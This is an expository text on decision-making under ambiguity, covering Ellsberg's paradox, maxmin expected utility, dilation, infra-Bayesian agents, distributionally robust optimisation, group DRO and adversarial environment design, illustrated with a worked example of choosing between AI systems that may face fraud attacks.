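Ellsberg found that people very often preferred "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because they knew the odds of the bets they chose. But no probabilities fit these choices. Write $r$, $b$ and $y$ for the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring "red" to "black" requires $r > b$. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires $b + y > r + y$, which means $b > r$.

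The choices also break Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which is closely related to Milnor's column linearity. "Red" and "black" pay the same amount if the ball is yellow. Raising that amount from $0 to $100 in both bets turns them into the other pair, and under the principle the preference should stay the same.

None of the four rules explains the pattern either. Every bet has a worst payoff of $0 and a best payoff of $100, so maximin and the Hurwicz rule rank all four bets equally. Minimax regret and the Laplace rule rank the two bets within each pair equally.

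Ellsberg tried his bets on colleagues and seminar audiences to find out whether people would stand by their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, but Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg tested him. Laboratory experiments from the 1960s onwards found that the common preference for known odds is systematic. A minority prefer the unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable.

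Howard Raiffa objected that the common choices are inconsistent when combined. In his example, a fair coin decides which bet a person holds. The first package is "red" on heads and "black or yellow" on tails, and the second is "black" on heads and "red or yellow" on tails. A person with the common preferences likes the first package better however the coin lands. Yet each package gives exactly an even chance of $100 whatever colour comes out of the urn, so the two seem equally good. Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem because it removes the unknown odds from both packages. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can therefore accept that the packages are equal and still prefer "red" to "black" when there is no coin.

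### Maxmin expected utility

A rule that does fit the common choices is *maxmin expected utility*. It takes each option's expected payoff under every distribution in the set, keeps the lowest, and picks the option for which that figure is highest:

$$\max_a \min_{p \in P} \sum_s p(s)\, w(a,s).$$

Here $P$ is the set of probabilities. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected winnings are $33 for "red", $0 for "black", $33 for "red or yellow" and $67 for "black or yellow", so ranking the bets by these amounts reproduces both common preferences.

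*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; published 1989) supplied axioms for an existing idea, taking the minimum expected utility over a set of probabilities. It weakened the standard theory's *independence* axiom, which applies to mixtures, such as a coin toss that decides which of two bets the player gets. Under independence, anyone who prefers one bet to another must still prefer it after both are mixed with any third bet in the same proportion.

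Independence fails in the urn when the third bet is "yellow". Mixing "black" with "yellow" half and half gives a one-in-three chance of winning however the 60 balls divide, since one bet gains whatever the other loses. Mixing "red" with "yellow" could give as little as one in six. So "red" is better than "black", but mixing each with "yellow" reverses the ranking, because "yellow" hedges "black" but not "red". Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option pays the same in every condition and so can't hedge anything, an axiom they call *certainty-independence*. Another axiom, *uncertainty aversion*, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either, much like Milnor's convexity.

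They add three routine requirements: a complete and consistent ranking, continuity, and a preference for options that do at least as well in every condition. They prove that a chooser who meets all five requirements acts as if applying the formula above to some set of distributions. If the chooser prefers at least one option to another, the choices determine that set uniquely.

In this theorem the set describes the chooser's behaviour, and it need not match the set of probabilities consistent with the evidence. A cautious manager with good records could make choices that reveal the same set as those of a bold manager with poor records. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer another reading, in which the set lists the distributions that are actually possible in a statistical problem. Under that reading, the theorem supports Wald's minimax criterion.

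In the running example, suppose the organisation treats ordinary and shifted use as equally likely when there is no attack, but gives only a range for the probability of attack, $q$. The expected payoffs are then 30 for K, $60 - 40q$ for B and $80 - 90q$ for C.

| Option | $q=0.05$ | $q=0.4$ | $q=0.6$ | $q=0.75$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (present process) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| B (cautious AI system) | 58 | 44 | 36 | 30 | 20 |
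| C (powerful AI system) | 75.5 | 44 | 26 | 12.5 | −10 |

B and C both do worse as $q$ rises, so their lowest expected payoff is at the highest $q$ the organisation considers possible. Maxmin expected utility picks C if that value is below 0.4, B if it is between 0.4 and 0.75, and K if it is above 0.75. The lower end of the range has no effect, so a security team that wants to change the decision should look for evidence about the upper end. Proving that attacks happen at least 5% of the time, for example, would not change the choice.

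Plain maximin is the case in which the set contains every distribution. For each option, one of these distributions puts all its weight on the worst condition, so the option's lowest expected payoff is its worst payoff, and the rule chooses K as before. Using bounds on $q$ also avoids the Laplace rule's problem with relabelling. If the security officer splits attack into two kinds with the same payoffs, the limits on their combined probability stay the same, and so does the choice.

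Excluding the extremes can also restore the value of testing. In the earlier trial, maximin ruled out adopting the new system whatever the results. In a simpler version, staff settle 60% of requests and the new system settles either 90% or 30%. If the organisation admits any probability from 0 to 1 that the system's rate is 90%, maximin still favours keeping the staff. But if it can say that this probability is at least 0.2, adopting the system only after at least seven successes in ten trial requests has a worst-case success rate of about 65.7%, which beats 60%.

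The choice depends on where the bounds come from, since a bound of 0.39 instead of 0.41 would switch it from B to C. Machine-learning researchers often use the set of all distributions within some distance of their training data, but they still have to decide how large that distance should be.

### Other rules for the same set

Several other rules use the same set of probabilities but lead to different choices. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveyed them. Two years later, Gilboa and Marinacci wrote that none had won the agreement Savage's theory once had. To compare the rules, suppose the organisation allows for any attack probability from 0.05 to 0.6. Maxmin expected utility then picks B, because B's lowest expected payoff is 36, compared with 30 for K and 26 for C.

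*Alpha-maxmin* extends the Hurwicz rule to sets. An option's score is

$$\alpha \min_{p \in P} E_p[w(a)] + (1-\alpha)\max_{p \in P} E_p[w(a)],$$

where $E_p[w(a)]$ is the option's expected payoff under distribution $p$. With $\alpha = 1$ it is maxmin expected utility. B scores $58 - 22\alpha$ and C scores $75.5 - 49.5\alpha$, so the rule picks C when $\alpha$ is below about 0.64 and B when it is above. Like the Hurwicz weight, $\alpha$ has to come from the chooser's own attitude. With $\alpha$ below 1 the rule can also violate uncertainty aversion.

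For each option, Ellsberg's own proposal averages the expected payoff under the chooser's best guess at the distribution and the lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. The more the chooser trusts the best guess, the more weight it gets. If the organisation's best guess for the probability of attack is 0.2, this amounts to acting on a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. With more than half the weight on the best guess, that probability falls below 0.4 and the organisation picks C.

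The smooth model, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, replaces the minimum with a second average. The chooser puts a probability $\mu$ on each distribution in the set and scores an option by

$$E_{\mu}\big[\varphi(E_p[w(a)])\big],$$

where $\varphi$ is an increasing function. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the two averages collapse into one and the chooser maximises ordinary expected payoff. If it bends downwards, a gain under a favourable distribution counts for less than an equal loss under an unfavourable one.

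Suppose the organisation thinks the attack probability is either 0.05 or 0.6 and finds the two equally credible. If $\varphi$ is linear, C beats B by 50.75 to 47. If $\varphi$ is logarithmic, B beats C by 45.7 to 44.3 after the scores are converted back into payoffs. Klibanoff and colleagues note that maxmin expected utility is the limit as aversion to ambiguity becomes infinite. They consider it a main advantage of their model that it separates what the chooser believes, described by $\mu$, from how much the chooser minds not knowing, described by $\varphi$. Maxmin expected utility mixes the two.

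The smooth model requires the chooser to specify $\mu$, but someone who can't give a probability of attack may find it no easier to give a probability for each possible probability of attack. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give axioms for the model and study the case in which the chooser believes that data could reveal the true distribution. That belief is more plausible for a stable process than for a fraudster who changes methods every month.

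Isaac Levi's rule lets the chooser take any option that is *E-admissible*, meaning that it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set. C is best when $q$ is below 0.4 and B when $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so both are E-admissible. K is best only when the attack probability is at least 0.75, which is above the range, so the rule excludes it. K beats C when $q$ is 0.6, but B beats K throughout the range.

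Bradley's doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty compares this with a more permissive rule that Peter Walley favoured. Walley's rule excludes an option only if some single rival has a higher expected payoff under every distribution. Suppose the organisation could send half its requests to B and half to C, with 1 point deducted for running two systems. The expected payoff of this split is $69 - 65q$, which is never the highest, so Levi's rule excludes it. But the split beats B when attacks are rare and C when they are common, so Walley's rule allows it.

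Truman Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences uses the same comparison and adds a default. The chooser prefers one option to another only if its expected payoff is higher under every distribution in the set, and otherwise stays with the status quo. An organisation now using K would move to B, since even at $q=0.6$ B is worth 36 against K's 30. It would not move to C, either directly from K or after moving to B. An organisation already using C would keep it, because neither K nor B beats C across the whole range. Two organisations with identical evidence and payoffs could therefore keep using different systems only because they started with different ones.

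### Learning and dilation

A chooser with one distribution learns by Bayes' rule, replacing each probability with its value conditional on what happened. The standard procedure for a set is to update each distribution separately in this way and keep the results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains. This sometimes leads to *dilation*, in which the range of probabilities widens whatever the new evidence turns out to be.

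Take two coins. The first is fair. The second lands heads with some probability $t$, about which nothing is known, and the tosses are independent. Somebody tosses both out of sight and reveals only that they match. They match if both are heads, with probability $\tfrac12 t$, or both tails, with probability $\tfrac12(1-t)$. The probability that the fair coin landed heads is now

$$\frac{\tfrac12 t}{\tfrac12 t+\tfrac12(1-t)} = t .$$

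Since $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1, learning that the coins match widens the probability from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the coins don't match, the probability is $1-t$, which gives the same interval. The widening is therefore predictable before anyone learns whether the coins match.

Something similar can happen with tests of AI systems. Suppose good records show that half of a supplier's updates contain a serious flaw. Releasing a sound update has a payoff of 100, releasing a flawed one has a payoff of 0, and keeping the old version has a payoff of 40. The expected payoff of releasing the update is 50, so the organisation should release it.

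Now a colleague offers a free automated check that gives the right verdict with probability $t$, whether the update is sound or flawed. $t$ is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.95. (It could be below 0.5 if the supplier has tuned its flawed updates to pass.) After a pass, the probability that the update is sound is $t$, and after a fail it is $1-t$. The lowest expected payoff of release is therefore 30 after a pass and 5 after a fail. Both are below the 40 from keeping the old version, so an organisation that applies maxmin expected utility after seeing the verdict keeps the old version either way. Without the check it expected 50, so it should be willing to give up as much as 10 points to avoid the check, even though the check is free.

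With the same numbers, the organisation's plans are also inconsistent. Before the check, the plan "release whatever the verdict" is worth 50 under every distribution, "keep the old version whatever the verdict" is worth 40, and "release only after a pass" is worth $20 + 50t$, which could be as low as 35. The organisation therefore plans to release whatever the verdict, but it abandons this plan once it has the verdict, whichever it is.

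One reply is that dilation is less strange than it looks. Learning that the two coins match is evidence about how the fair coin landed, unless the other coin is fair too, but nobody knows which way the evidence points. The interval also leaves out a belief that the set of probabilities retains, that the probability of heads on the fair coin now equals the bias of the other coin. A few more tosses of the other coin would therefore narrow the range for both. The equivalent for the automated check is to run it on updates whose flaws engineers already know.

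This makes the beliefs easier to accept, but the organisation would still pay to avoid the check. Teddy Seidenfeld, one of the statisticians who first studied dilation systematically, attributes this to the maxmin rule. Levi's rule would still permit release after either verdict, because some distributions in the set make the update likely enough to be sound. The organisation could then carry out its plan, although the rule would not require it to.

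Permissive rules have their own difficulty with sequences of choices, and Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* uses it to argue against sets of probabilities altogether. Suppose one bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees $5. If the probability of rain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, Levi's rule permits turning down each bet when it is offered, and so missing a certain $5. A maxmin chooser who looks ahead avoids this particular problem, because they can see from the start that after taking one bet they will take the other to remove the risk of a loss.

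Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, examine two further remedies: changing how the chooser updates, and allowing only sets that don't dilate. Economists use a related restriction, which makes maxmin plans consistent provided the order in which information arrives is fixed. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider called sets that satisfy it *rectangular*. A rectangular set contains every combination of what might be true after one piece of news with what might be true after another.

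In the example, this means allowing for a case where the probability that the update is sound is only 0.3 after a pass and only 0.05 after a fail. The two verdicts are equally likely, so the overall probability of a sound update could be as low as 0.175. Release is then worth only 17.5 in the worst case, so the organisation plans from the start to keep the old version, and it follows that plan. Its plan is now consistent, but it has had to give up the one figure it had good evidence for, that half of the updates are sound.

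Some problems have this structure naturally. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) studies doctors who choose a treatment at each of several visits, when unrecorded factors affect both the choice and the result. If those factors are temporary, like a flare-up of symptoms, the uncertainty at each visit is separate, and working backwards from the last visit gives the best worst-case treatment at each stage. The method doesn't cover a hidden factor that persists, such as chronic frailty. The unknown reliability of the automated check also persists, since the same $t$ determines what both a pass and a fail mean.

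### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how an artificial agent should learn and act when the true environment may not be among its hypotheses, changes the updating instead. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to set it out in 2020. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent that uses reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards.

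The agent keeps a set of evaluators. Each consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over possible histories, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $c$, and values a plan with return $f$ at

$$\lambda E_\mu[f] + c .$$

The agent scores each plan by its lowest value over the set and follows the plan with the highest score. When it observes something, it restricts each distribution to the histories that are still possible. It then adds to the offset what the plan would have earned, on average, in the histories it has ruled out. Finally, it rescales the whole set, which corresponds to normalisation in Bayes' rule.

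The offset keeps plans consistent. Suppose the organisation with the automated check used this method, planned to release whatever the verdict, and then saw a pass. Releasing is worth $50t$ from the cases where the update passes, plus $50(1-t)$ from the cases where it would have failed and the organisation would have released it anyway. The total is 50 for every $t$. Keeping the old version is worth $20 + 50(1-t)$, which could be as low as 22.5. The organisation therefore releases, as planned. A critic can object that its decision depends partly on a verdict that it knows did not happen.

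Aryal and colleagues tested the agent mainly on *bandits*, problems named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and tries to maximise its total reward. As a check, they gave the agent a single evaluator and ran it on four ordinary two-armed bandits, where its behaviour exactly matched a Bayesian agent's.

In another experiment, an unknown process chose each arm's probability of paying 1 afresh before every pull. The probability lay between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which had the better worst case, and would have kept doing so however often arm 1 paid out. Aryal and colleagues consider it correct for the agent not to learn here, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched.

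The agent had lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents it was compared with, but each of those started out certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the permitted range would also have pulled arm 2.

The agent does learn in the "trap" experiment. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but no probability for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had a probability for both. The table gives results for agents that always took the action they currently rated highest.

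| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's when nearly all worlds were safe.

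The regrets fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of a trapped arm. If so, each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled that arm 99 times out of 100. It learned which arm gave higher rewards, then avoided that arm in case it was trapped. It could not find out that the world was safe, because the worse arm behaves the same way in both worlds.

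The same figures suggest that the Bayesian agent failed because its prior was extreme. If $r$ is the probability that the world is risky, an agent that knows which arm is better expects a reward of $0.7 - 10r$ from that arm and 0.3 from the other. A Bayesian agent would therefore avoid the better arm whenever it put $r$ above 4%. The experiment shows that a worst-case agent is protected against a prior of 1% when the true probability is 99%, but a Bayesian agent with a prior of 5% would have been protected about as well and would have lost about as much reward in safe worlds.

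Whether the infra-Bayesian agent learns depends on what its designers leave without a probability. It could learn from past rewards in the trap experiment, where the arms stayed fixed during a run and it had a prior over them, but not in the experiment with changing probabilities, where it had no such prior. Aryal and colleagues have so far built the agent only for problems with a few possible outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

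## Which deployment conditions count as possible?

The results of applying worst-case rules, like the infra-Bayesian agent's learning, depend on earlier decisions, above all on which deployment conditions someone listed as possible.

Suppose a manager in the running example points out that an epidemic could empty the office for a month. The present process would then have a payoff of −20, because nobody would answer requests. The cautious system would have a payoff of 10, because it could still handle routine requests. The powerful system would have a payoff of 0, because it would keep settling requests with no staff to catch its mistakes.

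| Option | Ordinary use | Shifted use | Attack | Epidemic | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (present process) | 30 | 30 | 30 | −20 | −20 |
| B (cautious AI system) | 70 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| C (powerful AI system) | 100 | 60 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Maximin now picks B instead of K, and it would do so whether such epidemics came every winter or once in a thousand years. A chooser with probabilities would react differently. Someone who puts the chance of attack at 80%, and splits the rest evenly between ordinary and shifted use, has expected payoffs of 30 for K and 28 for B, and so also starts with K. If this person adds the epidemic with probability $\varepsilon$ and scales the other probabilities down to make room, K's lead over B becomes

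$$2(1-\varepsilon) - 30\varepsilon ,$$

which is positive as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/16. An epidemic with a 1% chance would leave the choice at K. Under maximin, it is enough that the epidemic is on the list.

A maximin chooser can express how likely a condition is only by including it in the list of possible conditions or leaving it out. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, gives the example of a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a cheque for 1,000 euros that might bounce. Maximin takes the euro, even if the friend is rich and careful with money, because the rule ignores how likely the cheque is to bounce. The chooser can use what they know about the friend only by removing the bounced cheque from the list, and the cheque is better in every condition that remains.

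LaValle adds that for virtually any worst-case decision, one can work backwards to probabilities that would justify it, in this case a near certainty that the cheque will bounce. In the earlier calculation, K had the best expected payoff only if attack was at least 75% likely. So someone who adopts maximin to avoid making up probabilities may choose exactly as if they had assumed a strange one. A defender of maximin can answer that the chooser wants a guarantee and doesn't believe those probabilities. Working backwards also sometimes requires different probabilities for different options. If three options have payoffs (9, −1), (−1, 9) and (0, 0) under two conditions, maximin picks the third, but no single probability for the conditions would give that option the best average payoff.

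### Conditions in which every option fails

If the manager adds a nationwide network failure instead of the epidemic, and all three options have a payoff of −50 in it, maximin ranks them equally because their worst payoffs are the same. Leximin then compares the second-lowest payoffs, which are 30, 20 and −10, and still picks K. Minimax regret still picks B, because equal payoffs in the failure give every option zero regret there.

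Under the Hurwicz rule, the scores become $-50+80h$ for K, $-50+120h$ for B and $-50+150h$ for C, so C wins for every $h$ above zero. A cautious organisation with $h=0.1$, which would have kept its staff, now buys C, the boldest system, because the list of conditions includes a network failure that gives all three options the same payoff. By contrast, the order of the expected payoffs stays the same whatever probability below 1 the chooser gives the network failure, provided the probabilities of the other conditions stay in proportion.

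However likely the network failure is, the organisation has a good reason to strike it off the list, because the choice among K, B and C makes no difference when the network fails. But if every option in the table fails under some condition, the table may be missing an option. For example, a stock of paper forms might keep the office running, in which case both the network failure and the option of buying the forms belong in the table.

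### Distributions near the data

Engineers who train AI systems seldom list conditions by name. They usually have a large set of past cases, and they want a system that will still work if future cases differ somewhat from those. *Distributionally robust optimisation*, or DRO, chooses the system whose expected loss is smallest under the worst distribution within a set distance of the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q:\ d(Q,\hat P)\le r}\ E_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big].$$

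$\theta$ stands for the system's settings, $\ell(\theta,z)$ is its loss on case $z$, and $\hat P$ is the distribution of the past cases. The distance $d$ measures how far another distribution $Q$ is from $\hat P$, and the *radius* $r$ is the largest distance the engineers want protection against. This is maxmin expected utility with losses in place of payoffs and a set of probabilities built around data.

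Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They describe its modern form partly as a response to plain robust optimisation, which guards against every value in a set equally and is often too conservative for practical use. For one common distance, *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that a radius of zero gives the average over the data and a large enough radius gives the plain worst case. Engineers can choose a radius between these extremes.

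In the running example, suppose the organisation's records contain 60% ordinary use, 40% shifted use and no attacks. Let distance be *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A radius of $r$ then allows a share $r$ of the requests to move to worse conditions. For $r$ up to 0.6, C's lowest expected payoff is $84-110r$ and B's is $62-50r$, so C is best up to a radius of about 0.37. B is best from there to about 0.67, and K beyond that.

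Another measure of distance can give an entirely different answer. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $Q$ from $\hat P$ is the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the ratio of $Q$'s probability to $\hat P$'s. It is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to something that never happened in the data, so, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, a set built on this divergence contains only distributions over what the data already include. The organisation's records contain no attacks, so every distribution in the set gives them zero probability, however large the radius. At a radius of about 0.92 the set holds every possible mixture of ordinary and shifted use, and a larger radius adds nothing. C is the best choice at every radius, so an engineer could truthfully report that the choice is robust even if nobody had considered attacks by fraudsters.

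Swapping $Q$ and $\hat P$ in the formula reverses the restriction. The set then allows events that are not in the data, but every event in the data must keep some probability.

The *Wasserstein distance* treats a distribution as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Somebody must first decide how far apart any two cases are. If ordinary and shifted use are 1 apart and attack is 10 away from both, a radius of 1 allows at most a tenth of the requests to turn into attacks, and C remains the best choice. If attack is only 2 away, half of the requests can turn into attacks, and B is best. Total variation is the special case in which any two conditions are 1 apart.

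*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared the worst distributions that the two kinds of set produced in numerical tests and found the Wasserstein ones more realistic. That seems plausible for quantities such as demand, where 101 units is close to 100. Closeness between written requests is much less clear. A fraudulent refund claim may differ from an honest one by a single false date, so the two would be close if distance counts changed words but far apart if it measures the harm they do.

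### Who sets the radius

In most of the research, the method's developers also supply a procedure for setting the radius from the data. For its comparison, the 2016 paper on Wasserstein distance estimated a radius that would cover the true distribution with more than 95% probability. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) derives a radius with such a theoretical guarantee, but finds it too conservative in practice and recommends calibrating the radius by cross-validation or resampling instead.

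These procedures mainly address the risk that a sample misrepresents the population it came from. That risk shrinks as the sample grows, and so does the radius. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that a method with a vanishing radius guards against overfitting and does little about a real change in the environment. For a system trained in one environment and used in another, they show that the excess loss is at most

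$$L\cdot(\text{distance from the new environment to the set}) + \Lambda_r + (\text{terms that do not depend on } r).$$

$L$ is the most by which the loss can change per unit of distance between cases. $\Lambda_r$ is how much the worst distribution in the set would raise the loss of the system that was best in the old environment. A larger radius raises $\Lambda_r$ but reduces the first term, which reaches zero once the set includes the new environment. To find the best balance, an engineer needs to know how far away the new environment is, but can't learn this from the training data. Li and colleagues therefore assume that somebody knows either the size of the change or its direction, and cite an earlier result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible.

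Other researchers create artificial shifts from the data they have. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), many robust methods rely on heuristic or even arbitrary choices of the set's size, or radius. The paper's procedure orders each group's training cases by similarity, divides them into five equal parts, and holds out the part at each end in turn as a test. It then keeps the radius that gives the best accuracy on minority groups. This is a sensible use of the data, but even the held-out cases come from last year's requests.

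*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius of the ambiguity set by checking coverage, which is how often losses on batches of data stayed within the method's upper limit. In its test problem, a buyer pays 1 per unit ordered and 20 per unit of unmet demand. Coverage alone can't be the aim, because the search can always reach full coverage at the largest radius, where the buyer orders the maximum and never runs short.

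Setting the radius can explicitly involve probabilities. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the estimated likelihood that each feature of the data will shift to set the radius and a weight for each feature. An organisation that adopted DRO because it had no credible probabilities would have to produce some to use this method. These may be easier to estimate, though. A manager who can't say how likely an attack is may have a fair idea of how likely customers are to start writing longer messages.

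### Scoring by the worst group

A simpler approach divides the cases into groups and judges a system by the group on which it does worst. Suppose one group contains nine tenths of the cases and another contains the rest.

| | Large group (90%) | Small group (10%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 88% | 80% | 87.2% | 80% |

Model 1 is better on average, and model 2 is better on the worst group. The average favours model 1 only because the smaller group makes up a small share of the cases. If that share rose above about 26%, model 2 would have the better average as well. Judging models by their worst group amounts to allowing for any mixture of the two groups.

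The grouping matters as much here as the list of conditions does for maximin. Suppose an analyst splits the small group into two parts, one with three quarters of its cases and one with the rest. Model 1 might score 60% on both parts, while model 2 might score 90% on the larger part and 50% on the smaller, which keeps its average across the original group at 80%. The worst-group scores are now 60% for model 1 and 50% for model 2, so the ranking has reversed although neither model has changed.

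Splitting also makes the scores noisier. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 groups and it is tested on 50 cases from each, its lowest group score will typically be around 70% by chance alone.

Group DRO trains a system to do well on its worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) ran its best-known test in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They chose groups over divergence-based sets of distributions because a broad set of that kind can make models overly pessimistic by preparing them for implausible distributions. In their datasets, a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. They built one dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In a set of celebrity photographs, the task was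 to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men were rare. In a language task, the model had to judge how two sentences relate, and words like "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

| Dataset | Plain training: average | Plain training: worst group | Group DRO with early stopping: average | Group DRO with early stopping: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
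| Celebrity faces | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Group DRO alone achieved much less. With standard settings, it gained nothing on the faces, less than one point on the sentence pairs, and 17 points on the birds. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training case, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce, and the failures appeared only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or penalised large weights. This prevented a perfect fit, so some groups had to be left with higher losses. Plain training with early stopping left the rare groups with higher losses, and its worst-group accuracy on the birds fell to 6.7%.

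The method needs a group label for every training case and someone who already knows which clue is misleading. It protects only against new mixtures of the groups in the training data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested the harder case in which a whole group is missing from training. For example, a model might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons, then classify sketches. They compared nine training methods, including group DRO, on seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks. No method beat plain training's average accuracy by more than one point. When they tuned both methods on data like the training data, group DRO scored 65.5% and plain training scored 67.0%. Even when they tuned on data from the missing group, which they did not regard as a fair test, group DRO scored 68.4% and plain training scored 68.9%.

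The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Group DRO helped when the feared condition was a larger share of a known group, but not when it was a new group, which no mixture of the known groups contains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that every such method assumes something about how new data will resemble old data, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

Two years later Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, suggested that differences between the methods came mostly from the complexity of the models they produced. They recommended plain training with a penalty on complexity, tuned by leaving out one training group at a time. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that this way of tuning worked worse than using a sample from all the training groups.

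Both comparisons used image classifiers that are small by current standards, so their results may not apply to today's systems. Some recent work has turned to how the set of possible conditions is designed. The 2025 paper on hierarchical sets extends group DRO to changes within a group, which allows for a rare group that looks different in real use from its few training examples. According to the 2026 analysis by Li and colleagues, a robust method can improve on plain training when someone supplies information about the coming shift that the training data lack.

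### Letting an adversary build the conditions

Developers can sometimes generate conditions instead of collecting them. In *unsupervised environment design*, a developer supplies a simulated environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program sets them while an agent trains. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) showed that the usual ways of setting these features correspond to the decision rules in Milnor's work. Placing the walls at random corresponds to the Laplace rule, and training an adversary to place them where the agent will score lowest corresponds to maximin.

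Random walls almost never form a maze, so the agent doesn't learn to get through one. The adversary soon learns that the agent scores lowest when the goal is completely walled in. As with the network failure in the running example, every possible agent then gets the same score, so the agent can't learn anything from this layout, and a maximin adversary can't lower the score further by building a different one.

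Dennis and colleagues replaced the low score with regret. Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs together. An adversary builds the maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt it several times. The method estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

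The adversary now gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents score zero. It gets the most reward for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Agents also score more for reaching the goal quickly, so the adversary's best choice is the easiest maze that the protagonist can't solve. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to build harder mazes to keep getting reward, so the protagonist trains on increasingly difficult mazes without anyone having to plan the sequence.

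Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy if the three programs reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist respond as well as they jointly can. They also prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and the payoffs for success and failure are far enough apart, minimax regret chooses such a policy. Maximin and random placement do not guarantee this.

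They then tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people, with 50 attempts per method on each.

| Training method | Corresponding rule | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | Laplace | 0% | 0% |
| Adversary minimising the score | Maximin | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | Minimax regret | 40% | 18% |

In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. At first, limits on the adversary's strength kept the task feasible. Once the researchers removed the limits, the maximin adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable.

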